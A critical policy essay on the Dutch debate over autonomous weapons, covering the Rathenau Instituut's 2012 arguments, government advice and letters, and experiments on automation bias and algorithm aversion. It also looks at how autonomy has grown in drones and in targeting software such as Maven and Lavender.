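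That conclusion goes too far. A robot that understands less than a soldier might still kill fewer civilians if it held its fire whenever it was unsure. This would have to be tested in realistic surroundings, and the result could differ between an empty border zone and a market. The researchers are more convincing when they say that the rules need interpretation. A programmer can tell the robot to hold fire when in doubt, but someone still has to decide how much doubt should stop it from firing.

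### Two problems with the ban

In its 2012 message to politicians, the Rathenau Instituut called for a ban on autonomous armed robots, arguing that someone must be held responsible for any unwanted result. The book gives this as the reason for keeping a person in the loop. The call resembled a declaration from a 2010 Berlin workshop organised by a committee that Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and two others had founded to limit armed robots.

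Yet the same book argues that the operator in the loop may not be responsible. One reason is that he sees abstract images, as in the cubicle warrior argument. Another is that he may come to rely so heavily on the machine's advice that he no longer really chooses. Arkin's governor could make this worse by giving the operator an excuse if he shoots the farmer with its approval, though he is plainly to blame if he overrides a warning.

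The researchers could reply that the commander remains responsible, but autonomous weapons are also used under a commander. Or they could argue, as the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus does, that a careless operator is still negligent. This is a better reply, but it only works if the operator had the time and information to be careful. Responsibility then depends on how much control he has, and his presence alone does not guarantee it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn came close to giving up the original argument in 2018, when they wrote that there may be many reasons to renounce some autonomous robots, but that unclear responsibility is "probably not among them".

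The second problem is that the responsibility gap concerns self-learning weapons, while the proposed ban covers every autonomous armed robot. By the book's definition, people can predict and trace what a fixed program does. If the program has a defect, the maker has a duty of care. If the robot works as designed and kills the farmer because it cannot recognise a spade, the person who sent it there is to blame.

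The wider ban therefore needs other arguments. One is the need to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it applies mainly where civilians are present and weakens as machines improve. The message to politicians also states that decisions about life and death must not be automated. That would cover any program aimed at people, however accurate, but it is a moral conviction that neither the message nor the book develops much. Read literally, the ban would even include the Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's anti-missile gun. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have fitted the researchers' reasons better.

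### From a ban to a definition

The Dutch government did not take up the ban at first. In 2015 the AIV/CAVV advised against even a moratorium. They expected autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years, and thought it impossible to separate forbidden research from civilian work on the same technology. They gave this control three elements:

- People make informed, conscious choices about using the weapon.
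- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- The weapon has passed realistic tests, and its users have had proper training.

A commander can meet the committees' standard for human control without choosing the individual target, though pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not enough. The committees would allow weapons with people out of the narrow loop if a commander has judged beforehand that the attack will be lawful. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies over an area and attacks the enemy radars it finds there. The 2012 researchers wanted a person to make each decision to kill, so the two groups could mean very different things by "human control".

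In *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), the foreign and defence ministers, accepted the advice. They saw no responsibility gap and no need for new rules. They also rejected in advance "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those with no human control even in the wider loop. They gave up little by doing so, because the committees doubted that any state would want such a weapon. A moratorium had little support abroad either, with only five of the 121 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, where states discuss the subject, in favour.

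By 2019 the Rathenau Instituut was asking first for clarity about what meaningful human control involves, rather than for a ban. It argued that politicians could properly discuss how to regulate autonomous weapons only once this was clear. In 2012 the institute had taken a firm position on whether the Netherlands should support the rise or the dismantling of such weapons, but it now presented this as an open question for public debate. The change is sensible given the problems with the original argument, but it left parliament without a recommendation on the main issue.

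In 2021, by contrast, the government's advisers, the AIV/CAVV, urged it to seek an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and to regulate partly autonomous ones. Their description of the weapons to be banned is inconsistent. In one place it covers weapons that select and attack individual targets without human involvement, and in another, weapons that teach themselves rules and act without any human intention behind them. The Harpy might fit the first description but not the second.

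The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the cabinet's reply, fully accepts the recommendation to seek a ban. The ministers warned against a definition so broad that it would include the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air defence missile, or so narrow that the ban would have little effect. They declined to adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control, because shooting down a missile at sea requires less control than fighting in a crowded city. That is a reason not to set one level for every case, but a government could still specify what each case requires. The ministers called the committees' criteria, such as the type of target, the area and the duration of use, good starting points.

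None of this shows that the institute changed Dutch policy. None of the four experts the committees list as consulted in 2015 was from the institute, and the ministers' 2016 letter does not mention it. The 2021 advice cites the institute, but for an article on China's rise in research. Campaigners and scientists had also been calling for a ban for years.

The 2022 letter describes the situation in June of that year, and both Dutch policy and the UN talks may have changed by late 2026. States had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014, and in a formal group of government experts since 2017. They had agreed on eleven guiding principles and on the need to preserve human judgement, but not on how to define an autonomous weapon, what human control means or whether a ban was needed. Because the convention works by consensus, some states and campaigners wanted to negotiate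 elsewhere, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The Dutch cabinet preferred to stay because it doubted that a treaty without the military powers would be effective.

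## From supervised to autonomous weapons: forecasts, experiments and later practice

The Rathenau researchers feared creeping autonomy, in which lethal decisions gradually pass from operator to machine without any single decision to hand them over. The operator might still press the button but no longer judge the target himself.

### How an operator becomes a supervisor

According to the Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book, the American forces wanted autonomous robots mainly because tele-operated ones cost more to build and need a crew. One of the main aims of Future Combat Systems, an American weapons programme costing more than 200 billion dollars, was to let a single soldier launch a large robot attack. The robots would have to coordinate as a swarm. In 2003 the Americans tested 120 small reconnaissance aircraft that kept in contact in this way.

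Someone who directs a swarm cannot watch through every camera. Even the operator of one drone has to combine information from many sources, which the researchers thought nearly impossible for a person and much easier for software. So the software sorts the information and recommends what to do. The operator unconsciously comes to rely on the software, which starts the shift Sharkey described from being in the loop, to on the loop, to out of the loop.

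Cost and overload are good reasons to expect armed forces to give machines more work, but they do not show that operators stop thinking. The book cites no experiment for that psychological claim.

The researchers also missed a strong military reason for autonomy, despite having the evidence for it. They describe how Iraqis intercepted a Predator's video in 2009, how a virus recorded the commands sent to Predators and Reapers in 2011, and how Iran captured an American spy drone, perhaps by disrupting its controls. They treat these incidents as a danger of using robots. But the incidents are also a reason for an army to let a drone finish its mission alone, because it would then not depend on a radio link. In the slides *Killer Robots & Just Another Weapon (?)* (2019), Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor of war studies at the Netherlands Defence Academy, lists the absence of vulnerable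 data links among the advantages of autonomous weapons.

### Do people follow the machine?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or to the enemy. In most rounds, they then received an opinion, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

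In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners know just enough to be overconfident. However, they measured how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

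In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

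These percentages are too low because they seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusted for age, skill and other differences, they estimated 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians. The cadets still did better by about the same ratio.

Their finding on algorithm aversion is more doubtful. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis has 516, so it must include the many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing one's answer, so a cadet who was right,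 heard the AI agree and kept his answer seems to count as having rejected good advice.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had far more experience with AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets did respond sensibly to one clue, changing their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. But they are students, and they were identifying drawings of aircraft for a tiny bonus on a course grade, which is very different from deciding on a strike.

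People rely on a machine much more when they cannot check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the part of a drone operator. They saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

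The robot told people that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It then agreed or disagreed with their identifications at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than chance.

This is alarming, but the participants were not foolish. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should generally defer to a more accurate adviser, and nobody had told the participants that this one was guessing. Their mistake was to trust a machine without knowing how accurate it was. An army can reduce that problem by testing the machine and giving crews the results. Holbrook and colleagues also state that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets.

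The most realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), suggests the opposite. Its researchers built a replica of an AI system used for military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without any evidence.

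The complaint applies to the 2012 book, and the Israeli study is the best evidence here about trained people. The study does not settle the matter, because the book predicted that reliance would grow with use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen the machine give correct recommendations for six months may behave differently from people using a replica in an experiment. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same crews over months and occasionally insert a wrong recommendation.

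Trained crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little in war. In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

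Crews may also defer to a machine for reasons these experiments barely examine. One is concern for their careers. *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know*, an article from the Modern War Institute, points out that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. Another reason is time pressure. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who also supervises semi-autonomous drones. If the drones send him a list of targets during a fight, he may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

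An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software can also remove options before anyone sees them. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants could always see both possible answers, friend or enemy. But if software discards a thousand targets and gives a commander the remaining ten, the commander may examine all ten carefully and still have left most of the selection to the machine.

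### The forecasts

The 2012 book reproduces a 2005 Pentagon chart that shows robot autonomy rising steadily as human intervention falls. The Pentagon expected autonomy to overtake remote control in 2010 and robots to be able to act autonomously by 2020. Royakkers, Daemen and van Est rejected this forecast because military robots clearly could not operate by themselves in the next few years.

Whether the forecasts were right depends on the definition of autonomy. The Dutch member of parliament Salima Belhaj wrote in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021) that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Yet *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a report funded by the Dutch defence ministry, states that supervised and fully autonomous systems had been in operation for decades in more than thirty countries. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal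 count as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. Belhaj calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it also lacks meaningful human control.

The chart was a poor forecast because it placed following a road, avoiding obstacles, recognising targets and choosing tactics on a single rising line, when these abilities developed separately. An American helicopter system chose its own landing place in 2014, and a year later an unmanned aircraft refuelled in the air by itself. Neither task involved deciding whether to attack anyone. Armed forces can also abandon autonomous weapons. In the 1990s the US Navy gave up an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal list among highly autonomous weapons.

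The researchers found the US Air Force's forecast more credible. It expected its first armed autonomous aircraft in 2047, which they called realistic given the investment at the time. It is too early to tell whether that date is right for a large aircraft that could take over a fighter pilot's work. The date was already wrong for small aircraft when the Air Force set it, because the radar-hunting Harpy was in service by then, although the book's definition excluded it as a single-use weapon.

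The book also put self-learning armed robots some decades away. In 2015 Royakkers and van Est still thought it "highly doubtful" that machines able to act autonomously in complex surroundings and make moral decisions would arrive within a few decades. Machine learning came to targeting sooner than they expected. American forces already use it to identify targets through the Maven Smart System, which advises people and does not fire. The forecast combined learning and firing in one future machine, but armed forces could adopt machine learning without letting the software fire.

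The 2012 researchers' warning about cheap copying held up better. They called the spread of armed robots the biggest and most underestimated problem, because the technology was easy to copy, the parts were on sale and much of the research was open. By 2019, according to Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, at least sixteen countries had armed drones, as did Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthi rebels in Yemen. This confirms that rebels would get armed drones, but not that they would copy them, since a friendly state can also supply them. It also doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets, and a group with plenty of willing pilots may have little need for autonomy.

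### Osinga and the Goalkeeper

Osinga disputes that autonomous weapons are a revolution, writing in his slides that there is "not much new under the sun". He begins the history after 1945 with guided bombs and automated weapons such as the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's anti-missile gun. He continues with missiles that need no guidance after launch and, from 2001, armed drones that navigate and track targets by themselves. Machines that recognise targets would be the next step.

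This did not entirely reassure him. He expected autonomous weapons to spread, feed an arms race and make politicians readier to use force, and he thought a ban would neither come about nor work. But he expected Western commanders to want to keep control. They could limit a weapon beforehand to certain places, times and types of target, and would remain responsible for what it did.

The Goalkeeper supports his account of the history. Navies have long let a machine decide to fire, but they have not gone on to let machines hunt people, probably because the gun's task is unusual. An incoming missile leaves a person hardly any time to react, its speed and course distinguish it from most other things over the sea, and it has nobody on board. A man with a rifle in a village differs in all these respects, so decades of experience with the Goalkeeper tell us little about whether a machine could judge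 him.

The Rathenau researchers feared exactly such a long series of small steps. They could accept Osinga's whole account of the past and still ask at which step somebody should have stopped to decide. Osinga's answer is that a commander sets limits in advance. That is a good answer for a gun on a ship, but a weaker one for a weapon that flies over a town, because the commander cannot know who will be in the street when it arrives.

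### Where autonomy has grown

A weapon may be capable of more autonomy than soldiers allow it. The South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun has a setting in which it fires by itself, but according to Belhaj, in practice a person had to approve each attack.

The Turkish Kargu is a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. Belhaj writes that it can select targets independently, that 20 to 30 can attack together, and that Turkey ordered 500 of them. She quotes a UN report on the drone's use in Libya, which says that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating forces and engaged them remotely. The quoted sentence is evidence that Kargus were in Libya, but it does not establish that one of them picked out a person to kill without an operator.

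In Ukraine, both armies have used small attack drones that can follow a target once a pilot has marked it, and complete the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the link is gone. Some makers also advertise drones that search for targets themselves, but this doesn't prove that soldiers use them that way. Kahn and colleagues cite *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 study of Russian and Ukrainian AI drones by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

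Many of these drones fly only once, so the 2012 book's definition excludes them. This weakened the analysis considerably. The researchers thought mainly of expensive aircraft with professional crews and wrote little about weapons cheap enough to use up by the thousand. They even quoted Sharkey's prediction that a robot would soon replace the suicide bomber, although their own definition does not cover such a robot.

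They also overlooked a problem for assigning responsibility. Unlike a Reaper, which returns with its recordings, a one-way drone destroys its records along with itself. Belhaj wants every autonomous weapon that the Netherlands develops or buys to be able to carry a device that sends its data to a database. This would help, but under heavy jamming the data may never arrive.

The other large change has taken place in command posts. Ukraine uses programs such as Delta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and recommend actions. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues report that before that war, an American corps with Maven and 20 people had matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from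 the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

This is almost exactly the 2012 mechanism, in which fewer people handle more data and a machine sorts it. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each has on average a hundredth of the time for every target. We can't tell from the ratio whether the software does the tedious part and leaves them free to think about the difficult part, or whether they simply approve what it offers.

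Israel's use of the Lavender program in Gaza shows that whether humans stay in the loop can be the wrong question. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of a confidence threshold for many targets at once. Operators were still in the loop, but even a careful one could do little about a threshold that was too low.

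### The Dutch Reapers

The Netherlands chose the Reaper, as the researchers had predicted in 2012, and ordered four unarmed ones in 2018. In June 2023 the defence ministry announced that it would arm them, an option it had kept open.

Arming the Reapers did not make them more autonomous, because a crew member still has to decide to fire. The decision to arm them was also public, so parliament could debate it. The ministry would not have to make a public announcement before giving the same crews new software that searches the video and suggests targets.
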